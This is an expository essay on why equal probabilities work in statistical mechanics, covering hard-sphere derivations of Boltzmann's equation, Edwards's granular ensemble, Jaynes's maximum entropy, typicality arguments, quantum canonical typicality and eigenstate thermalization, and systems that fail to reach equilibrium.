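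They prove that motion preserves this distribution, and from it they derive the usual formula for entropy and, as an approximation, the usual formula for free energy. They do not determine when the distribution is ergodic.

They are right that the theory can be stated precisely without ergodicity. But Liouville's theorem had already shown that the uniform distribution is stationary, and many systems, including every Toda chain of more than a few particles, have other stationary distributions too. The construction resolves Simon's worry about the formulation of the theory, but it does not explain why we should expect a real system to follow the uniform distribution instead of another, and so does not explain why the theory's predictions succeed.

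### From colliding spheres to fluids

Boltzmann's equation of 1872 describes how a gas reaches equilibrium, which none of these results does. It gives the rate at which collisions change the number of molecules with each position and velocity. To derive it, Boltzmann assumed that molecules about to collide have independent velocities, as Maxwell had in 1867. But if the same molecules meet repeatedly, directly or through others, their velocities can become related. Quanta Magazine's *Epic Effort to Ground Physics in Math* explains that a proof has to show such repeated collisions are rare.

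Oscar Lanford proved this for hard spheres in 1975, but only for a small fraction of the average time between a molecule's collisions, which in ordinary air is less than a billionth of a second. In *Hilbert's Sixth Problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) removed that restriction for spheres in a box without walls, proving that Boltzmann's equation describes the gas for as long as the equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. They broke complicated collision histories into small pieces and showed that the repeated collisions make enough of these pieces improbable.

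The proof takes a limit in which the number of spheres N grows while their diameter ε shrinks. In three dimensions, Nε² stays constant, so halving the diameter requires four times as many spheres. Each sphere then collides about as often as before, but the spheres together fill half as much of the box. By also letting the collision rate grow, Deng and colleagues derived two standard sets of equations for fluid flow, the incompressible Navier–Stokes–Fourier equations and the compressible Euler equations. David Hilbert had called for such a derivation in 1900.

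The proof allows the collision rate and the duration to grow only very slowly, because their product has to stay small compared with the square root of ln|ln ε|, where ε is measured in box widths. This square root is 1.8 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰ and only 2.8 when ε is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann Equation from Hard-Sphere Dynamics*, add that a similar derivation for dense fluids is far off, that forces with unlimited range remain an open problem, and that the smoothness conditions exclude shock waves.

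Deng and colleagues also need an assumption about how the gas starts. They draw the position and velocity of each sphere at random from one distribution, independently except that the spheres may not overlap. The distribution can be uneven, with more spheres on the left than on the right, for example, so the proof does not require equal weights over the whole energy surface. But drawing the spheres this way is nearly the same as giving equal weight to all microstates in the starting macrostate, meaning those with the same density and distribution of velocities.

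This assumption also answers Loschmidt's objection about reversed velocities. In a gas that has just been reversed, the velocities are correlated in exactly the way needed to repeat the earlier collisions in the opposite order. Drawing the spheres independently is extremely unlikely to produce such a state. The difference between past and future therefore comes from assuming that the spheres are independent at the start. The theorem does not explain why real gases should start that way.

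### Grains that do not move

Heat is far too weak to move the grains in a heap of sand, so until someone disturbs the heap, no motion can even out the probabilities of their arrangements. In the late 1980s the British physicist Sam Edwards and his colleague Robert Oakeshott nevertheless assumed that all stable packings of the same grains in the same volume are equally probable. Volume then plays the role that energy plays in a gas, and the logarithm of the number of packings plays the role of entropy.

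*Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (2016) lists ergodicity as a further assumption of this theory. This assumption makes sense for grains only if something, such as repeated tapping, moves them from one packing to another. The evidence for equal probabilities is mixed. *Is there a Granular Potential?* (2022) describes successful applications of the theory to tapped grains, including grains with friction. It also describes simulations of small sets of discs of two sizes, where packings with equal volumes did not always have equal probabilities.

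Even a few dozen grains have too many packings to list. According to *When you can't count, sample!* (2022), most researchers therefore thought that simulations could not test the assumption directly. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues tested it without a complete list in *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture* (2016). They simulated 64 frictionless discs of slightly different sizes, each with a hard core and a soft shell. They started from random arrangements of the hard cores, suddenly added the shells, and let the discs push one another apart until they stopped moving.

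Every starting arrangement leads to one final packing, and all the arrangements that lead to the same packing form its basin. A packing's probability is the volume of its basin divided by the total volume. Martiniani and colleagues measured the basin volumes of a sample of packings and corrected for the sample's bias toward large basins. They then divided the total volume by the average basin volume to get the number of packings, Ω.

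They tested whether the probabilities pᵢ were equal by comparing ln Ω with −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, after subtracting the same constant from both. The two quantities are equal only if every packing has the same probability. For two packings with a probability of 1/2 each, both are 0.69. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, ln Ω is still 0.69 but −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ falls to 0.33.

When the discs were tightly squeezed, the two numbers differed, and a packing's probability depended on its pressure. The difference shrank as the discs covered less of the area, and it disappeared at about 82% coverage, which is roughly the point below which the 64 discs come loose. From simulations of up to 128 discs, the researchers estimated that very large numbers of discs come loose at about 84%, and that their packings become equally probable at about the same coverage.

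This supports Edwards's assumption where it matters most, because real grains are hard to compress and are usually close to this threshold. But the result is for frictionless discs in two dimensions, and the researchers could not establish that it holds in three. *Critical evaluations of different implementations of Edwards volume ensemble* (2025) compares versions of the theory using real spheres with different amounts of friction, packed by tapping or shearing.

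The equal probabilities in the simulation also depend on how it began. The hard cores started as a fluid in equilibrium, in which all arrangements without overlaps are equally probable. The packings are then equally probable only because their basins are equally large. Preparing the discs differently could make some packings more probable than others, even at the threshold.

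## Jaynes and maximum entropy (from 1957)

In 1957 Edwin Jaynes argued that physicists can justify their predictions without knowing how a gas moves, which is what ergodic theorems and computer simulations are used to establish. He divided statistical mechanics into physics, which identifies a system's possible states and their properties, such as energy, and inference, which is reasoning from incomplete information. Inference works the same way for a gas as for a die. On this view, the equal-probability postulate describes what a physicist should believe about the microstates, so it needs no support from ergodicity. Jaynes held that if experiments disagreed with the standard formulas, the formulas would still have been the best estimates possible from the available information.

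### Measuring uncertainty

The principle of indifference applies only when the evidence does not favour any possibility. Jaynes needed a rule that also covers partial information, such as a known average energy. His rule uses the quantity

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

which measures how evenly the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on are spread. H is 0 when one case is certain, 0.69 for a fair coin and 1.79 for a fair die. The American engineer Claude Shannon had introduced it as a measure of information. According to *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an introduction to the 1957 paper, Jaynes saw that Shannon's quantity and the entropy of Boltzmann and Gibbs follow from the same logic. His principle of maximum entropy is to choose, among the distributions that fit what we know, the one with the largest H.

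Strimmer (2026), in *From Physics to Statistics*, shows that the main results follow from an inequality named after Gibbs, without the usual calculus. For any two distributions q and p over the same cases,

H(q) ≤ −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the two sides are equal only if q and p are the same. The reason is that ln x is never greater than x − 1, so Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) = 0.

Suppose first that we know only the list of n possible cases. Let p give each case a probability of 1/n. The right-hand side is then ln n for every q, so H is at most ln n, and only the uniform distribution reaches that maximum. Maximizing entropy therefore gives every case the same probability.

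Now suppose we also know that some quantity f, with the value fᵢ in case i, has an average of F. Consider the distribution

pᵢ = e^(λfᵢ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ makes the average equal F. For any q with the same average, the right-hand side of the inequality is ln Z − λF. This is also the value of H for p itself, so no distribution with that average has a larger H.

If the cases are the states of a physical system and f is its energy, λ is −1/kT, where T is the temperature. The result is Gibbs's canonical distribution, which physicists use for systems that exchange heat with their surroundings. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes points out that Gibbs had derived it in 1902 by the same procedure, minimizing the average logarithm of the probability for a given average energy. Gibbs did not clearly explain why he chose that quantity. Jaynes thought that Shannon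 had supplied the reason by proving that H is the only measure of uncertainty that meets certain natural requirements.

### A die that averages 4.5

Jaynes illustrated the method with a die, an example discussed in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014). The die has averaged 4.5 over many throws, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die, and we know nothing else about it. Maximizing entropy makes each face more probable than the one before by the same factor, e^λ. For an average of 4.5, λ is 0.371 and the factor is 1.449.

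| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the six faces known | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Average of 4.5 also known | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

Jaynes connected these probabilities with frequencies by counting sequences of throws. The number of sequences of N throws with given frequencies grows roughly as e^(NH), so the maximum-entropy frequencies can occur in the most ways. For example, frequencies that rise in equal steps from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six also give an average throw of 4.5, but their H is 1.595 instead of 1.614. For 1,000 throws, about 70 million times as many sequences have the frequencies in the table as have these.

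This count is a reason to expect those frequencies only if the sequences are about equally probable, which is the assumption that prevented learning in Carnap's urn. That assumption is doubtful here, because the chance that a fair die averages 4.5 or more over 1,000 throws is below 1 in 10⁷⁷, so this die is almost certainly loaded. The loading determines the frequencies, and there is no obvious reason why most ways of loading a die should give the ones in the table. Jaynes agreed that his count does not prove that these frequencies will occur, and claimed only that they are by far the most likely if the calculation includes every constraint that operates in the experiment.

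If we know only the expected number of heads in a series of coin tosses, maximum entropy makes the tosses independent. Jaynes thought this was right because it would be arbitrary to assume a correlation without information about one. But Laplace's coin with an unknown bias has the same expected number of heads as a fair coin, and its tosses are not independent. Someone who applies maximum entropy directly to the tosses can never learn about such a bias from the results.

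The method indicates how reliable its predictions are. Jaynes estimated the chance that an impurity atom that moderately prefers some sites in a crystal would reflect a neutron. The estimate was 0.48 with a typical error of 0.35, so it was nearly worthless. For a gas, the typical relative error is about 10⁻¹², because there are so many microstates.

### When a prediction fails

Jaynes imagined two people watching the same experiment. Mr. A knows the averages of two quantities, and Mr. B also knows the average of a third. If A's prediction for the third quantity stays wrong however often they repeat the experiment, A should conclude that the calculation left out a constraint, which the error can help identify.

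Jaynes concluded that maximum entropy is most useful when its predictions fail. His main example was the origin of quantum theory. By 1900 physicists knew that Gibbs's method, applied to classical mechanics, gave the wrong heat capacities, and that real systems had less entropy than it predicted. The missing fact was that energy comes in discrete levels, as Planck found for radiation, Einstein and Peter Debye for solids, and Niels Bohr for single atoms.

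No experiment could refute the rule itself, because any set of frequencies maximizes H under some constraint. If the frequencies pᵢ are all above zero, we can set fᵢ = ln pᵢ, and the exponential formula with λ = 1 returns the same pᵢ. Jaynes replied that all of probability theory works this way. If a coin keeps landing heads 60% of the time, we give up the assumption that it is fair and keep the rules of probability.

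A particular choice of constraints can still be wrong. Suppose our die averages 4.5 but shows a six in only 25% of throws, instead of the predicted 35%. If we add this as a second constraint, the predicted share of fives rises from 24% to 34%, which we can check. But each new constraint leaves less to predict. Five independent constraints, including the average, fix the shares of all six faces, so the method then predicts nothing beyond the data we put in.

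A proposed constraint is a discovery only if it predicts something new or has independent support. The energy levels easily pass this test, since a single constant, h, helps to explain the radiation of hot bodies, the heat capacities of solids and the light that atoms emit. But quantum theory changed the list of possible states, which in Jaynes's scheme belongs to physics, rather than adding another known average. The failed predictions showed that something was wrong, but not whether it was the list, the information or the rule for assigning probabilities. A physicist who treated equal weights as a physical postulate, as Tolman did, would have had the same clue.

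### Why milk mixes with coffee

If the probabilities describe only what we should believe, it is unclear how they could explain anything that happens. Meacham discusses this objection in *Contemporary Approaches to Statistical Mechanical Probabilities*, using the example of milk poured into coffee. The usual explanation is that the milk soon spreads out in the overwhelming majority of microstates compatible with freshly poured milk, so it is overwhelmingly likely to spread. But if "likely" means that a rational person would expect it, the explanation rests on a fact about rational belief, even though the milk would spread whatever anyone believed.

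One reply is that the probabilities also depend on facts about the world, such as a person's evidence. Meacham answers that the evidence makes no difference, because the question of why freshly poured milk spreads already specifies the starting macrostate. Evidence also can't change how a person initially weighted the microstates, if rational people respond to it only by ruling out possibilities and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The laws of motion are facts about the world too, but we can include them in the question. We then ask why, given these laws and this starting macrostate, the microstate was one of those that lead to mixing, and the only answer left is that we should have expected it.

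Another reply is that statistical mechanics does not explain such events at all, and that the only real explanation is the exact starting microstate together with the laws of motion. Meacham thinks this gives up too much, because textbook explanations of why gases spread would then add nothing to our understanding. It would also be hard to see why scientists accepted statistical mechanics in the 19th century, when they already knew that gases spread. The standard explanation of photosynthesis would fail too, because it relies on chemical processes that are only very probable. Meacham calls any final verdict premature but considers the objection a severe challenge.

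Jaynes (1993), in *Inferential Scattering*, compares two ways of assigning probabilities to the states of about a quart of water heated from 20 to 100 °C. In principle, we could start with the probabilities for the cold water and follow them through the equations of motion. Because the motion preserves phase volume, the number of reasonably probable states would not grow. Applying maximum entropy to the hot water gives about e^(6.5 × 10²⁵) times as many such states. Yet Jaynes was confident that both calculations would give the same final energy.

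He explained this by pointing to what changes when we heat the water again. The pot is never in exactly the same place, and we never turn on the switch at exactly the same point in the electric current's cycle. Each repetition therefore leads to a different small set of states, scattered within the enormous one. An effect that occurs every time cannot depend on which small set resulted, so we can use the large set to predict it. Like Myrvold, Jaynes treats the simpler distribution as a substitute for a calculation that nobody can carry out.

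This explains why a physicist can ignore the microscopic history of the water. But it assumes that heated water behaves the same way every time, which Jaynes took from experience and which is the kind of fact the critics want explained. In Fermi's chain, the return of energy to the lowest mode is also reproducible, but a distribution based only on the total energy fails to predict it. Jaynes could have added the chain's starting shape to the information. But we have to know something about how each system moves to know that the shape still matters after 30,000 time steps, while the history of hot water soon stops mattering.

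Igelspacher, Tumulka and Vogel argue in *Grand-Canonical Typicality* (2026) that a theory of subjective probability could not treat events without observers, such as the formation of stars before humans existed. The objection is weak as stated, because people today can have reasonable beliefs about ancient stars. Jaynes noted that geology depends on inferences about the past. Meacham makes the stronger point that such beliefs played no part in forming the stars.

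### Knowing a value and knowing an average

Igelspacher and colleagues also question the use of averages. Suppose someone looking for a car knows only that its latitude is 50° N. They should spread their belief along that circle of latitude, and it would be absurd to include other latitudes just because they average 50°. Similarly, a physicist who has measured the energy of an isolated gas knows its value, at least approximately. The microcanonical distribution fits this knowledge, whereas the canonical distribution includes every possible energy and fixes only the average.

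Boltzmann's seven molecules show the difference. If they share exactly seven units of energy, a given molecule has no energy with probability 0.46. If we know only that the total is seven on average, maximum entropy gives 0.50. It also gives a 1 in 256 chance that the molecule has eight or more units, which is impossible if the total is exactly seven.

With 10²⁴ molecules, the canonical distribution puts nearly all its probability within about one part in 10¹² of the average energy, so it gives practically the same pressure and heat capacity as the microcanonical distribution. This is a good practical reply, but it implies that the canonical distribution is a convenient approximation and that the microcanonical one better describes what the physicist knows.

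The French physicist Roger Balian suggested that averages make sense for the parts of a larger system, because there are many parts and their energies differ. Igelspacher and colleagues respond that we should then derive the distribution for a part from the microcanonical distribution for the whole, which makes maximizing the entropy of the part unnecessary. They justify the microcanonical distribution by typicality, without appealing to anyone's knowledge. In *Entropic Inference* (2012), Caticha defends maximum entropy more generally by attributing its apparent failures to confusion between four kinds of constraint. This fits the car example, where the mistake is to treat a known value as a known average.

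### The choice of description returns

For a continuous quantity x with probability density p(x), Jaynes extended his definition by imagining a list of separate cases that becomes ever finer. In *Prior Probabilities* this leads to

H = −∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/m(x)] dx,

where m(x) describes how densely the cases lie around x. As long as m changes along with the variable, the result is the same whichever variable we use. But if we know only the range of x, the distribution with the largest H is proportional to m. We therefore need to know how to represent ignorance before we can use the rule, and Jaynes acknowledged that this was the old problem again.

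Boltzmann's two kinds of cell show how much the result depends on m. If we know the average energy of a molecule moving in three dimensions, maximum entropy gives Maxwell's law when m is even over velocities, but not when it is even over energies. The reasons to prefer velocities come from experiments and the laws of motion, not from ignorance.

Jaynes's remedy was to look for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, a method he later used for Bertrand's chords. He also applied it to Laplace's unknown chance of success, p, by imagining a crowd of people who have read conflicting newspapers and hold very different beliefs about the next trial. They all receive the same new evidence, which multiplies each person's odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Jaynes called the crowd completely ignorant if this leaves the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. The beliefs must then be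 spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, which gives p a density proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)] instead of Laplace's uniform one.

After s successes in n trials, with at least one success and one failure, the probability of another success is then s/n instead of (s + 1)/(n + 2). Jaynes thought this also fitted the way chemists reason. If one sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water, they conclude that the rest will too, while Laplace's rule gives only 2/3 for the next sample. However, the density has an infinite total, and it can't be turned into proper probabilities until there has been at least one success and one failure. Jaynes read Laplace's uniform density as the belief of someone who has already seen one of each, and accepted that the right choice depends on what we know about the experiment. A person who knows that both results are possible should use Laplace's density,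 so the method still requires judgment about the starting point.

### The same formula on different grounds

Blumenthal, Claussen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics*, compare maximum-entropy modelling with the physics of equilibrium. They base the former on Sanov's theorem, which concerns many independent samples from a known reference distribution. The probability that N samples have frequencies q instead of the reference probabilities p falls roughly as

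e^(−ND), where D = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

If we learn the average of the samples, then among the frequencies that match it, the most likely are those with the smallest relative entropy D from the reference distribution. When the reference distribution is uniform, they also have the largest entropy H. Maximum entropy is therefore reasonable when we have many samples and good grounds for the reference distribution.

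This picture is harder to apply to a gas. A sample of the whole gas would be a complete microstate, and Blumenthal and colleagues point out that the number of particles, up to about 10²³, far exceeds the number of samples anyone could collect. They instead base the distribution on the second law of thermodynamics and statistical mechanics. We could treat each molecule as one sample, as Boltzmann did with his urn, but we would then have to make the physical assumption that molecules behave like independent draws.

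The exponential formula is the same for the die and the gas, but λ has a different role in each. For the die, we chose λ = 0.371 to match the average, and putting two dice side by side changes neither one's λ. For a gas, λ is −1/kT. A thermometer can measure T, and if two gases at different temperatures touch, energy flows between them until their values of λ are equal.

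## What most states do, and the low-entropy past (1993–2026)

Energy flows from a hot gas to a cold one whatever anyone knows about them, so Jaynes's critics wanted an account of the equal weights that does not depend on belief. Since 1993 the mathematical physicist Joel Lebowitz, his colleague Sheldon Goldstein and others have revived one that goes back to Boltzmann. They use phase volume only to establish what nearly all the microstates in a given set do, and they call that behaviour typical.

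### Majorities instead of probabilities

Suppose a box holds 10²⁴ molecules that hardly affect one another. By phase volume, fewer than one microstate in 10^(8 × 10¹⁹) has less than 49% or more than 51% of the molecules in the left half. Now suppose someone has just released the gas from the left half. Lebowitz and Goldstein argue that nearly all the microstates it could be in lead to an even spread. The exceptions need specially coordinated velocities, like those of Loschmidt's reversed gas. We should therefore expect the gas to spread, and we don't need exact probabilities to reach that conclusion.

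Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, compares such claims to the statement that 999 out of 1,000 balls are red. This is a fact about the balls, not about anyone's beliefs, but it does not tell us which colour to expect unless we also know how people draw the balls. Someone who can see them and prefers white will pick a white one. Similarly, the fact that most microstates lead a gas to spread out does not explain why a particular gas did so, unless we add that gases rarely start in the exceptional microstates.

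Showing that nearly all microstates have some property is also not enough to conclude that the gas has it. Whichever microstate the gas is in, nearly all microstates differ from it, but it would be absurd to conclude that the gas is in a different one. Defenders of typicality therefore consider only differences that matter to macroscopic physics. Reichert (2023), in *The ergodic hypothesis*, takes equilibrium to be the macrostate that fills nearly all of phase space, if there is one.

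Reichert also proves that typical microstates spend nearly all their time in equilibrium. Let ε be the share of phase volume outside equilibrium. The averaging argument used for Khinchin's theorem shows that at most a share √ε of microstates spend more than a fraction √ε of their time outside equilibrium. In the box of 10²⁴ molecules, at most one microstate in 10^(4 × 10¹⁹) spends more than that same fraction of its time away from an even spread. This holds whether or not the gas is ergodic.

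The philosopher Roman Frigg objected in 2009 that a large region of phase space does not attract microstates merely by being large. Reichert's theorem does not answer this objection, because the microstates with every molecule on the left make up only one part in 10^(3 × 10²³), far less than the fraction of exceptions the theorem allows, so they could all be exceptions. We have to study the molecules' motion to rule that out. Deng, Hani and Ma did this for hard spheres, proving in effect that nearly all the microstates in a given starting macrostate follow Boltzmann's equation.

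### Most by which measure?

"Most" also requires a measure of size. In the toy gas of 100 molecules, most arrangements are close to evenly spread, but uneven spreads would be more common if we gave every possible number of molecules in one half the same weight, as Laplace's rule of succession does.

Lebowitz and Goldstein require a measure that stays the same under the motion, because microstates cannot become more or less numerous by moving. Phase volume meets this condition, but so do other measures. In Werndl's simplest example, nothing in the system moves, so every measure meets the condition.

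In 2012 the Israeli philosopher Itamar Pitowsky tried to derive the measure from counting. A series of n coin tosses has 2ⁿ possible results, and he measured a set of results by its share of that total. He then extended this measure to infinite sequences. If we write heads and tails as 0 and 1, each infinite sequence becomes a binary fraction between 0 and 1, such as 0.0110…, and the measure becomes ordinary length. Pitowsky concluded that length is the correct measure for the numbers from 0 to 1, and that other cases reduce to this one.

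Werndl replies that there are other ways to match sequences with numbers. If x is the binary fraction, we could match the sequence with sin²(πx/2) instead. Sequences that begin with two zeros still make up a quarter of the total, but they now cover only the numbers from 0 to 0.146. The result depends on the choice of description, as it did with Bertrand's chords. For Myrvold's ball, which jumps from x to 4x(1 − x), the measure given by this second matching stays the same as the ball moves, but length does not. Pitowsky's argument cannot be right if it supports using length for every system, however the system moves.

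Werndl's own proposal connects the measure to the ways people prepare systems. She requires that motion leave the measure unchanged, and that a set have measure zero exactly when every preparation of interest gives it zero probability. Like Malament and Zabell, she assumes that these preparations are translation-continuous. She also assumes that for every region of phase space, at least one preparation has some chance of putting the system there. It follows that the microcanonical distribution is a suitable measure, and that any other suitable measure agrees with it about which sets have measure zero.

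This connects majorities to experiments, but only when the exceptions have exactly zero volume. The microstates that would keep a released gas on the left for the next minute have a small positive volume. Werndl has a second theorem for such exceptions. It assumes that shifting a region slightly changes its probability only slightly. Like Khinchin's theorem, it does not cover a gas that someone has just pumped into the left half of a box. For such a gas, "most" has to mean most of the microstates in the starting macrostate.

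Igelspacher and colleagues gave a different reply in 2026. They held that a system in thermal equilibrium, by nature, behaves like the overwhelming majority of microstates with the same energy and other conserved quantities, and that we can take this as the definition of equilibrium. We then find out how systems in equilibrium behave by studying what most microstates do.

Equilibrium can be defined as behaving like most possible microstates, but we still need evidence that real systems behave that way. Coffee left on a table overnight stops changing, which is the usual test for equilibrium. The coffee also behaves like most of its possible microstates, but this doesn't follow from its having stopped changing, since some systems stop changing without behaving that way. Igelspacher and colleagues also define "most" using what they call the natural measure, which won't persuade someone who asks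 why that measure is the right one.

### A small part of a fully known whole

In quantum mechanics, equal probabilities can arise even with complete information about the whole system. In *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024) compare a point in phase space to a pure state, the most precise description that quantum mechanics allows. A pure state can combine several possible measurement outcomes, each with a number called its amplitude. The probability of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude.

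Facchi and Garnero (2017), in *Quantum Thermodynamics and Canonical Typicality*, consider two spins, each of which can point up or down, in a pure state that combines "both up" with amplitude √a and "both down" with amplitude √(1 − a). If a is 1, both spins point up. If a is 1/2, the state still describes the pair completely, yet each spin by itself is up or down with probability 1/2. No measurement on one spin alone could distinguish it from a spin whose direction was set by a coin toss. Physicists call two systems entangled when the pair is in a pure state but neither system is.

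In 2005 and 2006 two groups proved that something similar happens in almost every pure state of a large system. Popescu, Short and Winter, in *The foundations of statistical mechanics from entanglement*, compare two descriptions of a small part. One comes from a randomly chosen pure state of the whole, and the other from giving all the allowed states of the whole equal probability. If the part has d possible states and the whole has D, the distance between the two descriptions is on average at most

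d/√D.

Distance here means the largest possible difference in the average result of a measurement on the part, where results lie between −1 and 1. For 100 spins, D is 2¹⁰⁰. For a group of 10 of them, d is 2¹⁰, so the average distance is at most 2¹⁰/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹². The chance that a random pure state gives a distance above 10⁻¹⁰ is less than 1 in 10^(8,000,000). But for a group of 50 spins, the bound rises to 1, which rules out very little.

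*Canonical Typicality* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2005) gives a short proof that shows where the agreement comes from. Suppose a small part of a system has two energy levels. With the total energy fixed, its surroundings have 3 million possible states when the part is in the lower level and 1 million when it is in the upper one. A random pure state of the whole system has 4 million amplitudes. The probability of the lower level is the sum of the 3 million squared amplitudes that go with it, and the individual differences average out over so many terms. In nearly every pure state, this probability is within about 0.0005 of 0.75, the value we get by counting all 4 million states equally.

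The number of states available to a large environment falls exponentially as the part's energy rises. The same argument therefore gives Gibbs's canonical distribution for the part, so Goldstein and colleagues named the result canonical typicality. The Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger had described some of the argument's steps in 1952.

Goold, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *The role of quantum information in thermodynamics*, present typicality as a substitute for the equal-probability postulate, which otherwise "has to be put in by hand". Facchi and Garnero claim that entanglement allows physicists to prove the postulate. This is too strong, because the proofs that exceptions are rare assume that the pure state is chosen at random, with equal areas in the space of pure states equally probable. The proofs still need equal weights, though only to support the much weaker claim that the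 actual state does not belong to an astronomically small minority.

*Canonical Typicality For Other Ensembles Than Micro-Canonical* (2023) extends the result to many uneven distributions over pure states, as long as each distribution is spread over enough states. Under each one, a small part of the system behaves the same way for nearly all pure states. That behavior depends on the distribution, so the choice of measure still matters.

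The theorems also do not describe how states change over time. The state in which all 100 spins point up is a pure state too, and experimenters often prepare simple states like it. Popescu and colleagues expect such a state to evolve quickly towards a typical one under most dynamics, but they do not prove it.

### Energy levels that look alike

The eigenstate thermalization hypothesis, which Joshua Deutsch and Mark Srednicki proposed independently in the early 1990s, fills part of this gap. An isolated quantum system has energy eigenstates, states of exact energy whose measurable properties never change. Every other pure state is a combination of these, and the size of each eigenstate's amplitude stays constant. If no two eigenstates have the same energy, the long-run average of a quantity is the average of its values in the eigenstates, weighted by the squares of the amplitudes. These weights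 depend on how the system started, so it is unclear why this average should match the one calculated with equal weights.

According to the hypothesis, a small part of the system looks nearly the same in every eigenstate of about the same energy. Suppose we want the share of atoms on the left side of a container. If the share is 0.5 in every eigenstate, the long-run average is 0.5 for any set of weights. If it is 0.9 in half the eigenstates and 0.1 in the other half, equal weights still give 0.5, but the actual long-run average could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. When the hypothesis holds, the starting weights don't matter because neighbouring cases lead to the same result, as with Poincaré's roulette wheel.

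A second condition is that the joint effect of any two different eigenstates on a small part of the system is close to zero. The part then stays near its long-run average at most times. Igelspacher and colleagues show that, under both conditions, a small part looks as it does in equilibrium at most later times, whichever pure state in the energy range the system starts in. This result is stronger than canonical typicality because it allows no exceptional starting states.

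Whether the hypothesis holds depends on the forces in the system, so physicists have to test it case by case. In 2008 Marcos Rigol and colleagues confirmed it in a simulation of five particles on a lattice of 21 sites, and simulations of many other small systems have since given the same result. The hypothesis also puts no limit on how long a system takes to settle.

### A swap that another swap undoes

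In *Foundations of statistical mechanics from symmetries of entanglement*, Deffner and Zurek (2015) sought to derive equal probabilities from a symmetry, without choosing a state at random. They start with two entangled spins in an equal combination of "up, up" and "down, down". They call the first spin in each pair the system and the second its environment.

Flipping the system's spin exchanges its probabilities of being up and down, and changes the pair to an equal combination of "down, up" and "up, down". If we then flip the environment's spin, the pair returns to its original state, so the system's probabilities must be what they were at the start. The second flip did not touch the system, so it cannot have changed them. The exchange therefore left the probabilities unchanged, which means they are equal and each must be 1/2.

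Deffner and Zurek call this symmetry envariance, short for entanglement-assisted invariance. When the system has more than two possible states, an action on the environment can undo every possible change to the system only if all the amplitudes have the same size. They define microcanonical equilibrium as a state that has this complete symmetry and in which all the system's possible states have the same energy.

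The symmetry is a fact about the state of the two spins, so this argument is quite different from an appeal to ignorance. But it works only because the amplitudes are equal. If the squared amplitudes were 0.9 for "up, up" and 0.1 for "down, down", flipping the environment would not restore the original state. We still have to explain why real systems have equal amplitudes. *Statistical mechanics from quantum envariance and exchange symmetry* accepts that complete entanglement is an idealization and that the argument describes equilibrium, not how a system reaches it, but adds that nearly equal amplitudes give nearly equal probabilities. Canonical typicality helps, because it implies that in nearly every pure state of 100 spins, 10 of them have this symmetry almost exactly. We would then have to explain why the actual state should be like most others.

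### Atoms that collide without settling

In 2006 Toshiya Kinoshita, Trevor Wenger and David Weiss produced a gas that did not settle into equilibrium. They used laser light to hold rubidium atoms in thousands of narrow parallel tubes, each holding 40 to 250 atoms, so that the atoms could move only along a line. Pulses of light then set two groups of atoms moving in opposite directions. The groups swung back and forth, passing through each other twice per cycle. After thousands of collisions, the velocities had not noticeably approached their equilibrium distribution, whereas atoms that can move in three dimensions need only a few collisions to reach it.

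When two equal particles collide head-on, they exchange velocities, so the collection of velocities stays the same. Boltzmann described this exception using molecules on a line between two walls. The quantum version is close to an integrable system, and its energy eigenstates do not all look alike.

Physicists can still give equal weights to the states that share the values of all the relevant conserved quantities. This leads to what they call a generalized Gibbs ensemble, which Igelspacher and colleagues also use for chemical reactions. For conserved quantities Q₁, Q₂ and so on, the probability of a state is proportional to

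e^(λ₁Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + …),

with one λ for each quantity. The repair works only if we know what the motion conserves, and neither ignorance nor a count of states could tell us that.

Disorder can also prevent a system from settling. In 1958 the physicist Philip Anderson showed that a single quantum particle can stay trapped in an irregular landscape even where it has enough energy to cross the barriers. In many-body localization, many particles stay trapped in this way even though they interact. In a 2015 experiment in Munich, researchers placed atoms on every second site of a row. The atoms soon spread over all the sites when the disorder was weak, but when it was strong, an excess remained on the original sites for as long as the researchers could reliably follow it.

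Physicists are much less certain that this trapping would last forever. John Imbrie proved in 2016 that it does for one kind of disordered chain, given an assumption about the spacing of its energy levels. In 2017, Wojciech De Roeck and François Huveneers argued that a rare stretch of weak disorder could act as a small heat bath, bring its neighbours into equilibrium and keep growing. Simulations from 2019 onwards suggested that the signs of permanent trapping seen in small systems weaken in larger ones, and that a stable localized state would need much stronger disorder than researchers had believed. As of 2025, physicists still disagreed about whether true many-body localization exists in very large systems or the particles just escape extremely slowly.

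Even if the trapping is permanent, canonical typicality applies to the trapped atoms, because its proof does not depend on how a system changes over time. In nearly all of the atoms' pure states, a small group of sites looks as it would at equilibrium, but the atoms would never reach one of those states from their starting state. This is the strongest evidence that counting states cannot by itself explain why systems settle into equilibrium.

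### The half-melted ice cube

The equal weights have so far failed only for unusual systems, but they fail for every system when we use them to infer the past. Meacham gives the example of a half-melted ice cube in a cup of hot water. If we give equal weights to all the microstates compatible with what we see, we correctly predict that the ice will almost certainly have melted five minutes from now. But the same weights imply that five minutes ago there was almost certainly no ice, only lukewarm water, when in fact the cube was larger and the water hotter.

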